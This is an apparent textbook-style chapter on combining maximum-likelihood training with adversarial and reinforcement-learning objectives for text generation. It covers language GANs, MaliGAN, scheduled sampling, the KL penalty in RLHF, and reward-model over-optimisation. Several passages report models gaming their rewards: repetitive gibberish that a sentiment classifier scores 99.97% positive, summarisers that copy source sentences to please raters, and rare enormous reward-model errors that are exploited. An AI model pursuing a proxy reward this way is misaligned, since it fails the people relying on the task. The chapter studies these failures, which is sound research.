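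The clearest ablation comes from visual dialogue, where a model answers a series of questions about an image. In *Are You Talking to Me?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017) pretrained a generator by MLE, then added three elements one at a time: a discriminator that scores whole answers, rewards for single words, and an MLE step after each adversarial update. They had each version rank 100 candidate answers by likelihood and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the human answer's position.

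| Training | Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | Human answer ranked first | Mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE only | 0.5411 | 44.32% | 16.47 |
| Adversarial, whole-answer reward | 0.5415 | 44.52% | 16.28 |
| Adversarial, word-level reward | 0.5506 | 45.56% | 15.30 |
| Adversarial, word-level reward, MLE steps | 0.5578 | 46.10% | 14.43 |

The MLE steps improved every measure, but somewhat less than the word-level rewards did. However, the test ranks answers by likelihood, which MLE trains, so it probably favours the last version. People judged only the first and last versions, and mistook 46% of the first version's answers and 49% of the last version's for human ones.

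The models in the two middle rows received no MLE updates after pretraining, yet they still did slightly better than MLE and showed nothing like the chatbot's soaring perplexity. Their answers were short, and the discriminator took one step for every 20 generator steps, whereas Li and colleagues gave it five steps for each generator step. A discriminator that is updated less often is less likely to become so much stronger than the generator that it rejects everything. Interleaving may thus be essential in some setups and a modest improvement in others.

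### The weighted-sum loss

Alternating between two kinds of update is nearly the same as minimising one combined loss:

L = −Σₓ π(x) R(x) − λ Σₓ p(x) log π(x)

The first term is the negative average reward and the second is the MLE loss, with a weight of λ. Write g_A and g_M for the gradients of the adversarial loss and the MLE loss, and η_A and η_M for their learning rates. An adversarial step followed by an MLE step gives

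θ₁ = θ₀ − η_A g_A(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η_M g_M(θ₁) ≈ θ₀ − η_A g_A(θ₀) − η_M g_M(θ₀)

The approximation replaces g_M(θ₁) with g_M(θ₀), and the error is proportional to η_A η_M, so it is small when both learning rates are small. If each cycle has a adversarial steps and m MLE steps, the whole cycle moves the weights roughly as the combined loss would, with

λ = m η_M / (a η_A)

With equal learning rates and batch sizes, λ is about 1 for the chatbot and both translation systems, and about 1/15 for LeakGAN. These values are only a guide, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient by its recent size, which changes the effective weight. The approximation also gets worse as the blocks get longer, and a generator can change a lot in 15 epochs before the next MLE update.

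The three-sentence generator shows how much λ matters. As before, sentences a, b and c have fixed scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and now each makes up a third of real text. If the generator can assign any probabilities it likes, the combined loss is smallest when

π(x) = λ p(x) / (C − R(x))

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

| λ | Probability of a | Probability of b and of c |
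|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1/100 | 94% | 3% each |
| 1/15 | 67% | 17% each |
| 1 | 36% | 32% each |

Without the MLE term, the probabilities of b and c fall to zero. Any positive λ keeps them above zero, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of a real sentence approaches zero, but if λ is small, they can still be very low. The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If all the scores were multiplied by ten, λ would have to be ten times as large to give the same result.

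### Where the two gradients agree

In the example, the MLE term and the reward want different things, and the generator ends up with a compromise. A GAN's reward isn't fixed, though, and this removes the conflict at the one point where training is supposed to end. When the generator matches the data, the best discriminator gives every text a score of ½. The gradient of the average reward is then

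Σₓ π(x) · ½ · ∇ log π(x) = ½ ∇ Σₓ π(x) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

Σₓ p(x) ∇ log π(x) = Σₓ π(x) ∇ log π(x) = 0

for the same reason, since p and π are equal. Both gradients vanish, so the data distribution remains a resting point for every value of λ.

Close to the data distribution, adversarial training with an ideal discriminator is a slow form of MLE. Suppose the generator writes some text slightly too often, so that π(x) = p(x)(1 + ε) for a small ε. The ideal discriminator scores that text 1/(2 + ε), or about ½ − ε/4. Substituting this score into the REINFORCE gradient gives, to first order, one quarter of the MLE gradient.

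In practice, the discriminator lags behind the generator, which can make the generator cycle, as in the toy experiment where it visited one cluster of data after another. In the simplest linear model of this cycling, the generator's error and the discriminator's response oscillate without dying down. The MLE term doesn't change the equilibrium, but it damps the oscillations by pulling the error towards zero regardless of the discriminator's response.

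Farther from the data, the two gradients can point in different directions. Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, tested this on an artificial task with a known set of correct answers. The model reads up to ten digits, picks one, and outputs the number of digits before it, the digit itself, and the number of digits after it. For the input 1, 8, 3, the correct answers are 0-1-2, 1-8-1 and 2-3-0. They trained a generator by MLE until it converged, continued with several kinds of adversarial training without further MLE, and measured both KL divergences.

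| Training | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Correct share of samples | Share of correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.620 | 6.663 | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| SeqGAN | 0.597 | 6.635 | 72.0% | 69.9% |
| StepGAN, weighted | 0.690 | 6.282 | 73.8% | 69.7% |
| MaskGAN | 1.092 | 6.120 | 75.5% | 61.3% |

(A strict reverse KL would be infinite, because every model sometimes gives an impossible answer. The finite values must rest on some minimum probability, so their order means more than their size.)

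SeqGAN barely moved from its starting point. The two methods that reduced the reverse KL most also increased the forward KL. This was clearest in MaskGAN, which made fewer mistakes but lost many correct answers. An MLE term would have worked against losing those answers, and probably also against some of the gain in accuracy.

The conflict becomes permanent if the generator can't represent the data distribution. MLE pushes the generator to cover all of the data, even if it then produces some bad samples, while the discriminator penalises those samples. The two gradients no longer vanish at the same point, and λ determines where the generator settles.

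### MaliGAN

Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, combine likelihood and adversarial training in another way. Their system, MaliGAN, uses the discriminator to estimate the likelihood gradient from the generator's own samples. Dividing the best discriminator's score D(x) by 1 − D(x) gives p(x) / π(x), which is the reward that makes REINFORCE the same as MLE:

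Σₓ p(x) ∇ log π(x) = Σₓ π(x) · [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] · ∇ log π(x)

Suppose real text consists of sentences A and B in equal parts, and the generator writes A 80% of the time. The ideal discriminator scores A at 0.385 and B at 0.714, so A gets a weight of 0.625 and B a weight of 2.5. The generator samples A four times as often, but each B counts four times as much, and the two sentences contribute equally, as they would in MLE. (In the formal version, the weights refer to a copy of the generator that is one update old.)

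Real discriminators aren't ideal, and the ratio is sensitive to their errors. A score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and one such sample can dominate a batch. Che and colleagues therefore divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch, and subtract a baseline that rises slowly during training. Normalisation also helps with signal loss. If three samples score 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, their normalised weights are about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.83, so the third is strongly reinforced even though all the scores are close to zero. But like LeakGAN's ranking, normalisation cannot separate samples with equal scores.

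Che and colleagues prove that the update still reduces the forward KL, given enough samples, if every score lies between ½ and its ideal value. The guarantee is weaker for small batches, because real text that the generator almost never writes would have an enormous weight but doesn't appear in the samples. Che and colleagues note this and consider it an advantage, since leaving out such extreme weights makes the gradient less noisy. But the forward KL penalizes the omission of exactly this text most heavily. MaliGAN has the same objective as MLE in theory, but in practice, like REINFORCE, it can't learn from text that the generator doesn't sample.

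MaliGAN's mixed scheme also trains the generator on real text. For each real sentence, the generator receives the first N words and completes the rest several times. The real words get an ordinary MLE update, and the completions get an update weighted by D/(1 − D). With N = 3 and the sentence "the kettle began to whistle", the generator would learn "the kettle began" by teacher forcing and then generate several endings. N starts near the full sentence length and shrinks to zero, so training moves from almost pure MLE to pure MaliGAN. In the experiment on newspaper sentences of up to 35 words, N began at 30 and fell by 5 at a time.

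This scheme normalises scores only among completions of the same beginning, so each real sentence provides its own training signal even if another sentence's completions score much higher. Che and colleagues expect this to protect against missing modes. The protection is temporary, because the real beginnings and the MLE updates are both gone by the end of training. The MLE updates are removed gradually, starting at the ends of sentences and reaching the openings last.

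Adversarial training improved perplexity in MaliGAN, contrary to the usual pattern. On the newspaper sentences, test perplexity was 138.2 for MLE, 125.3 for the basic version of MaliGAN and 123.8 for the full version with the mixed scheme. The ranking was the same on two sets of Chinese poems. Most of the gain on the newspaper text therefore came from the reweighted objective and the pretraining, which both versions shared. The mixed scheme accounts for at most 1.5 points, since the full version also includes other noise-reducing techniques.

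Che and colleagues think the discriminator prevents overfitting. MLE can fit chance patterns in a small dataset, but a generator that learned them would produce odd samples, which the discriminator would catch. This is plausible for datasets and models of that size, but better regularisation of the MLE baseline might also have closed the gap. Independent tests were less favourable. In Tuan and Lee's human evaluation of chatbot replies, judges found 36% of MaliGAN's replies coherent, against 51% for MLE, and also ranked MaliGAN's lower for informativeness.

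### Scheduled sampling and professor forcing

Two other methods also combine real text with the model's own output, and their names are easily confused with interleaved teacher forcing. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced scheduled sampling, in which the model trains by likelihood but sometimes reads its own previous token instead of the real one. It reads its own tokens more often as training proceeds. The method uses no discriminator or reward, and the target is always the next token of the real text, whatever the model has written so far.

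That last feature leads the model to learn the wrong distribution. Suppose the data consist of "good morning" and "sleep well" in equal parts, and the model now reads only its own tokens. If it writes "good" while the real text is "sleep well", it learns to continue "good" with "well". In the end it writes "good well" as often as "good morning". Guo and colleagues cite Huszár's 2015 proof that the method is inconsistent, meaning that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would not arrive at the data distribution. Interleaved teacher forcing avoids the problem because its likelihood updates always use beginnings from real texts, and the discriminator scores the generator's own texts as wholes.

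In *Professor Forcing* (2016), Lamb, Goyal and colleagues run a recurrent network in two modes, once on real text and once on its own output, and train a discriminator to tell the modes apart by the network's internal states. The network learns to make its states similar in both modes. Because these states are continuous, the gradient can pass through them without REINFORCE. The network also keeps its ordinary likelihood loss, so professor forcing is itself a mixed loss. Li and colleagues compare their teacher-forcing step to professor forcing and at one point call it that, but their step is plain MLE on human replies and does not compare internal states.

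### Mixing likelihood with a fixed reward

Researchers also combined MLE with rewards that don't come from a discriminator, such as a text's overlap with a human reference in translation and summarisation. This kind of reward is fixed during training, and its gradient doesn't vanish at the data distribution, so the balance between the MLE and reward terms determines which distribution the model learns, as in the three-sentence example.

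Ranzato and colleagues proposed MIXER in the paper that named exposure bias. It splits each sentence by position between MLE and REINFORCE instead of weighting the two losses. The model first trains with MLE alone, then learns the last two or three words of each sentence by REINFORCE and the rest by MLE. The share of REINFORCE then grows until it covers the whole sentence. Likelihood training mainly makes exploration manageable in this method, because the model starts by trying out endings for good beginnings. On German-to-English translation, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 for MLE to 20.73. MaliGAN's mixed scheme uses the same schedule but replaces the overlap score with a discriminator.

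In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a translation model by MLE until it converged, then kept a likelihood term in the second stage, maximising the average reward plus 0.017 times the log-likelihood. The reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences. The second stage raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French but made practically no difference on English to German (24.67 before, 24.60 after). Human raters saw no improvement from the second stage. The likelihood term may have kept the translations from getting worse, but the experiment can't show this because it didn't include a model trained without the term in that stage.

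Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) made that comparison in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They used ROUGE-L, an overlap score for summaries, as the reward and trained with a loss of

L = 0.9984 · L_reward + 0.0016 · L_MLE

They also trained one model with MLE alone, and pretrained another with MLE, then trained it on the reward alone. ROUGE-1 counts overlapping words, and human readers rated readability from 1 to 10.

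| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 38.30 | 6.76 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 |
| Reward and MLE | 39.87 | 7.04 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the best overlap score but by far the least readable summaries, a clear case of over-optimisation. Adding the likelihood term lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points and made the summaries slightly more readable than those of the MLE model. The likelihood term matters even at a weight of 0.0016 because the two losses are on different scales. The MLE loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a summary, while the reward is a single number between 0 and 1.

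## The KL penalty toward a reference policy

The likelihood term that Paulus, Xiong and Socher added to their reward needed a human-written summary for every article. The KL penalty in RLHF measures the policy's distance from a reference policy, so it can be computed without human-written summaries.

### The penalised reward

Let x be an answer, R(x) its score from the reward model and π_ref the reference policy. (The scores and probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the formulas here leave out.) Training maximises

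J = Σₓ π(x) R(x) − β KL(π || π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, each additional nat of divergence must raise the average reward by at least 0.1 to offset the penalty.

The reverse KL is an average over the policy's own answers, and so is the expected reward, so the two fit into a single score per answer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained their policy on

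R′(x) = R(x) − β log [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

As in MLE, the logarithm is a sum over tokens:

log [π(x) / π_ref(x)] = Σₜ log [π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / π_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

A program can therefore apply the penalty to each token separately. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that after "the kettle" the policy gives "purple" a probability of 20%, while the reference policy gives it 0.1%. The penalty for writing "purple" is 0.1 × log 200, or about 0.53. If the policy gives "began" a probability of 30% and the reference policy gives it 60%, the penalty for "began" is about −0.07, which is a small bonus. The penalty for a single token can be negative, but the average penalty over all the policy's answers is never below zero.

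Because R′ depends on the policy, the gradient has an extra term, −β Σₓ π(x) ∇ log π(x). This term is zero, so REINFORCE can treat the penalised score like any other reward.

Unlike SeqGAN's pretrained weights, the reference policy is used in every update. This takes memory and computing time, since the reference policy has to process every answer the trained policy generates.

The penalty has two parts:

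KL(π || π_ref) = Σₓ π(x) log π(x) − Σₓ π(x) log π_ref(x)

The first part is the negative entropy, so subtracting it rewards variety of any kind, including random tokens. The second rewards text that is probable under the reference policy. Early experiments used each part without the other, with different results.

### The best policy in closed form

Suppose that training could give the policy any probabilities at all. The best policy would then be

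π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

R(x) = β log [π*(x) / π_ref(x)] + β log Z

When the right-hand side replaces R(x) in J, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

J = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so J is largest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is hard to compute.

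For the three-sentence generator with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and a reference policy that writes each sentence a third of the time, the best policies are:

| β | Probability of a | Probability of b and of c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 32% each |
| 0.1 | 58% | 21% each |
| 0.03 | 93% | 3% each |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.005% each |

A difference of 0.1 in score between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. Answers with equal scores keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero probability, however high its score.

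The optimum is thus a reweighting of what the reference policy already writes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found a similar pattern in an image generator that its developers had tuned using RL with a small KL penalty. With 128 tries per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model missed every time. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of these, so RL had mostly made rare successes more frequent. But the comparison didn't include the same model tuned without the penalty, so the pattern may come from RL in general.

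Real policies can fall short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this using a known sentiment classifier as the reward. They estimated the best possible reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(R(x)/β). After two million training episodes, the policy earned clearly less than the optimum at the same KL distance, and longer training closed most of the gap. They could not estimate the optimum at large distances, because the reference policy hardly ever produces the continuations that carry most of the weight there.

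### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(R(x)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

This is most natural when the reward is a log-probability. Suppose R(x) is the logarithm of the probability that reply x is inoffensive, and β = 1. The reference policy writes reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time. A has a 25% chance of being inoffensive, and B is certain to be. Multiplying how often each reply is written by its chance of being inoffensive gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for A and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for B, so the best policy writes them equally often. This is the distribution of the reference policy's replies, given that they are inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = ½, the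 factor for A is 0.25², and the best policy writes A only 20% of the time.

At β = 1, Z is the share of the reference policy's replies that are inoffensive, which is 40% in the example. J can never exceed log Z, and training raises J toward that limit.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why RLHF needs the penalty. Without it, the best policy is collapsed even with a perfect reward model and unlimited exploration, so they regard mode collapse as a flaw in the objective. In the Bayesian account, the penalty is part of the target's definition rather than a fix added to RL.

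Korbak and colleagues also argue from experiments that RLHF succeeds because it fits a distribution, not because it maximises reward. RL without the KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution by the forward KL and is not equivalent to RL, gets results comparable to those of penalised RL. The argument is persuasive on fluency and variety, but the reward determines the target distribution, so a faulty reward still leads to a faulty posterior.

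The algebra is exact for any reward, but the interpretation depends on what the reward measures. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model to predict which of four answers people would choose, so the difference between two scores is the log odds of people choosing one answer over the other. exp(R(x)) need not be the probability of any event that one could observe. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on practical settings and doesn't yet explain why the average reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance.

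A simple case produces that relation. If the scores of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, multiplying the policy's probabilities by exp(R(x)/β) and renormalizing raises the average score by σ²/β and produces a KL distance of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ √(2 KL). At ten nats, the policy can gain about 4.5 standard deviations. Real scores needn't be normally distributed, and real policies needn't reach the optimum, so this is at best part of the explanation.

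### From KL control to RLHF

The penalty came to text generation from KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control in which an agent maximises its reward minus the KL divergence from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu et al., 2016) adapted two earlier algorithms of this kind. Ψ-learning used the policy from the previous iteration as the prior, which limits how fast the policy changes, and G-learning used a uniform prior. *Sequence Tutor* instead used a frozen network trained by MLE, so that the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the data.

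They contrasted this with earlier work, including MIXER, in which MLE only provides a starting point and RL then overwrites what the model has learned. Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the reverse KL. Multiplying it by c gives J, with c in place of β.

In their main experiment, on melodies, they trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63.3% to almost zero. A network that learned from the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or about 1 in 38. There were 38 possible actions at each step, so by that measure it was playing at random. The penalised networks stayed closer to the data through three million training steps, and listeners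 preferred their melodies to those of the MLE network. The listening test did not include the unpenalised network, so it shows that the whole method improved on MLE, but not that the penalty improved the music.

One of the three penalised variants kept only the penalty's log-probability under the frozen copy and dropped the entropy. In theory, its best policy always plays the best note. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best variant with the full penalty, perhaps because Jaques and colleagues still sampled notes at random after training.

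A second experiment, on drug-like molecules, showed that the penalty does little to prevent an exploit that is already probable under the reference policy. Jaques and colleagues noticed that a model could earn high scores with long chains of carbon atoms, so they added rules against this to the reward. Even then, the model trained with the KL penalty generated simpler molecules with more carbon than the MLE model did, partly because carbon is common in the data and therefore probable under the reference policy. A measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

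In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied KL control to chatbots that learned from recorded conversations with people. Without the KL penalty, the chatbots moved steadily away from the pretrained model and stopped producing realistic language.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, then brought the penalty into RLHF with a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise articles. They used the penalty to encourage variety, to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, and, in the story tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the human raters judged only style.

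When they removed the penalty and rewarded the model using the sentiment classifier alone, it answered every prompt with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced only slightly more varied gibberish, so keeping the text readable required the part of the penalty that refers to the reference policy.

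Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference policy. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance and adjusted β by up to 2% per update to reach it. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive stories and 10 for cheerful ones. At 10 nats, a typical continuation of only 24 tokens is still about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference policy.

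The KL penalty is better at keeping text fluent than at keeping the model to its intended task. In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model optimised for the lowest ratings while staying close to natural language. Because raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text. In the summarisation task, the penalised models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases, which Ziegler and colleagues attribute partly to raters using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

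*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same penalty, with a supervised summarisation model as the reference policy, and varied its strength to see how far optimisation could go. As the policy moved away from the reference, people at first liked its summaries better. With a weak penalty, the policy moved far enough to over-optimise the reward model, and people liked its summaries less even though the reward model kept predicting improvement.

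The citations trace the penalty to stochastic control, not to language GANs. In 2016, Jaques and colleagues credited KL control and cited no GAN. Ziegler and colleagues said in 2019 that they were following two papers by Jaques, and they cited no language GAN. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2020 summarisation paper had also worked on the 2019 paper. Researchers in both lines of work knew the early research on rewards for text. Ziegler and colleagues cited MIXER, Google's translation system and the summariser by Paulus, Xiong and Socher, but as examples of RL with automatic scores, not as the origin of the penalty. An unacknowledged influence remains possible, but a resemblance between the methods isn't evidence of one.

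### Whether the penalty improves the true reward

Because human judgements are expensive to collect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then trained policies against the proxies. They could therefore measure, at every point in policy training, how much of the gain in the proxy score was matched by a gain in the gold score.

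For policies trained by RL, the gold score roughly follows a curve

gold score = d (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π || π_ref)

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score rises until the KL distance reaches about 7 nats, then falls, and is back at its starting level at about 55.

Gao and colleagues then varied β. At a given distance from the reference policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, though a larger β made it level off earlier. In effect the penalty was a form of early stopping, much like the short runs and small learning rates of language GANs. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores at a given distance, so Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their other RL experiments.

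The closed-form optimum helps explain this. No policy at the same KL distance as π* has a higher average proxy reward, because such a policy would also have a higher J. The penalty therefore makes the policy efficient in proxy reward per nat, but only the part of the proxy that agrees with the gold model produces real improvement. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes explicit penalties as increasing proxy reward at the same distance without increasing true reward.

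When Gao and colleagues set β to zero, PPO still restrained the policy. PPO is a common RL algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent copy of itself, which also slows its drift from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

The experiment covers only one setting, with artificial judges, but its finding undermines the claim that the penalty steers training towards better answers. The penalty can still be useful, because early stopping helps only if someone knows when to stop, and β is a convenient way to set a limit in advance.

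*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these findings to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the same curve fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not prevent over-optimisation.

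*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose the policy copies the reference policy, except that once in 10,000 answers it writes a text with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The KL distance is only about 0.1 nats. If the reward model mistakenly gives that text a score of one million, the average reward rises by about 100, although the answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with a less extreme kind, for which the penalty can work.

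### Reasoning training with and without the penalty

The reward model's unreliability is a main reason for the penalty, but much recent training doesn't use one. Reasoning models learn from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as the turning point for this kind of training. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer is rated relative to the others. This avoids training a second network to estimate the expected score. The original version of GRPO included a KL penalty, but several later systems have dropped it.

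DAPO (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, argues that a rule that checks the answer stays valid however far the policy moves, so the policy doesn't need to stay near the reference for the reward to be reliable. Dropping the reference policy also saves memory. The two arguments are compatible, but only the second explains why moving far should be safe. It covers only what the rule checks, so the reasoning may be unreadable even when the final answer is correct.

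ProRL (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, kept the penalty in a run of more than 2,000 steps. The model had already been taught to reason using examples, so it had skills that further training could damage and that an untuned model would lack. As it moved away from the reference policy, however, the penalty came to dominate the loss and progress slowed. The researchers therefore occasionally replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, and restarted the optimiser.

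The closed form shows what such resets do. If every stage reached its optimum with the same reward, the policy after n stages would be

πₙ(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp(n R(x)/β)

This is the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/n. In the three-sentence example with β = 0.1, sentence a would have a probability of 58% after the first stage, 79% after the second and 91% after the third. Resets therefore let the policy move gradually further from the original model. The penalty still limits the movement within each stage, so with resets it works more like the prior in Ψ-learning, which limits how fast the policy changes, than like the fixed prior in Sequence Tutor. Real stages end before they reach the optimum, so the policy moves away more slowly than the formula implies.

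A policy may also stay near its starting point without any penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and found that RL models forgot less of what they could do before. Forgetting depended mainly on a model's KL distance from the original model, measured on the new task. RL reached good performance at a smaller distance because on-policy training uses the model's own answers, so it favours solutions that the model already writes fairly often. Lambert discusses the finding under implicit regularisation.

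A small example shows how strong this tendency is. A model writes sentences a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Sentences a and b are correct and score 1, while c is wrong and scores 0. Training with REINFORCE until c falls to 1% leaves a at 85% and b at 14%, a KL distance of 0.34 from the starting policy. The nearest policy with the same error rate writes a 66% of the time and b 33%, at a distance of 0.24. Supervised training on a teacher who writes b 99% of the time and c 1% would end at a distance of 1.33. On-policy training stays fairly close to the starting policy, though not as close as possible, and it loses some variety even between two equally good answers.

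This tendency doesn't replace the penalty when the reward is faulty. The model that produced gibberish for Ziegler and colleagues also learned from its own samples with PPO, and nothing kept it near natural language once the classifier rewarded something else. On-policy training favours a nearby solution if one earns full reward, but with a learned reward, the score may keep rising long after the text has stopped making sense.

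## What likelihood mixing and the KL penalty each prevent

The KL penalty compares the policy with another language model, while a GAN's discriminator compares the generator with real text. The two comparisons have the same mathematical form for one choice of reward. Likelihood mixing uses the same ratio of probabilities in a different way, so it prevents different failures.

### The discriminator's log-odds

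The log-odds of the ideal discriminator, D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + π(x)), are

log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log [p(x) / π(x)]

because the denominators cancel. If the log-odds serve as the reward, the generator's average reward is

Σₓ π(x) log [p(x) / π(x)] = −KL(π || p)

A generator that maximises this reward therefore minimises the reverse KL to the data.

If the discriminator learns to tell the policy's answers from the reference policy's, instead of from real text, its ideal log-odds that an answer x came from the reference policy are log [π_ref(x) / π(x)]. The average of these log-odds over the policy's answers is −KL(π || π_ref), which is the KL penalty with β = 1. Nobody has to train this discriminator, because both language models can compute the probability of any answer.

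In the kettle example, "purple" has a probability of 20% under the policy and 0.1% under the reference policy. An ideal discriminator would put the chance that the reference policy wrote it at 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%. The log-odds are −5.3, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives −0.53, the same penalty as before.

The link is exact only for the log-odds. SeqGAN uses the score D(x) as the reward, and the original GAN losses use log D(x) or log (1 − D(x)) separately. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) adds the two losses, which produces the log-odds. Che and colleagues show that a generator rewarded with log D(x) alone, plus an entropy bonus of weight τ, minimises the reverse KL to a distribution proportional to D(x)^(1/τ). That distribution shifts whenever the discriminator changes,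 which they consider a major obstacle to stable training.

The discriminator must also be ideal for the generator's current weights. If the generator takes several steps before the discriminator retrains, the π(x) in the log-odds is out of date. The KL penalty doesn't have this problem because the program recomputes both probabilities for every new answer.

### Discriminators that use the generator's probabilities

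Finn and colleagues wanted to connect GANs with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's recorded behaviour. They observed that an ordinary discriminator has to estimate both p(x) and π(x), although a text generator can compute π(x) exactly. Their discriminator therefore learns only an estimate p̃(x) of the data's probability and takes π(x) from the generator:

D(x) = p̃(x) / (p̃(x) + π(x))

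In practice, this means subtracting log π(x) just before the discriminator's last step, which converts a number into a probability. The learned part no longer has to change as the generator changes, because it is correct whenever p̃ equals p. Finn and colleagues expected this to make training more stable. They prove that a GAN with this discriminator and the log-odds loss is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning. They also point out that SeqGAN's discriminator doesn't use the generator's probabilities, even though SeqGAN computes them during pretraining.

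Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to single actions. Their method, AIRL, uses the discriminator

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where s is the situation, a is the action and f is a learned network. The log-odds give the policy a reward of f(s, a) − log π(a | s). At the optimum, f(s, a) equals the log-probability that the expert takes action a in situation s.

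For text, s is the text so far and a is the next token. If the expert is the reference policy, AIRL's reward at the optimum is

log π_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the KL penalty for one token at β = 1. So the penalty equals the reward that AIRL would learn from unlimited samples of the reference policy. RLHF simply reads that reward off a language model.

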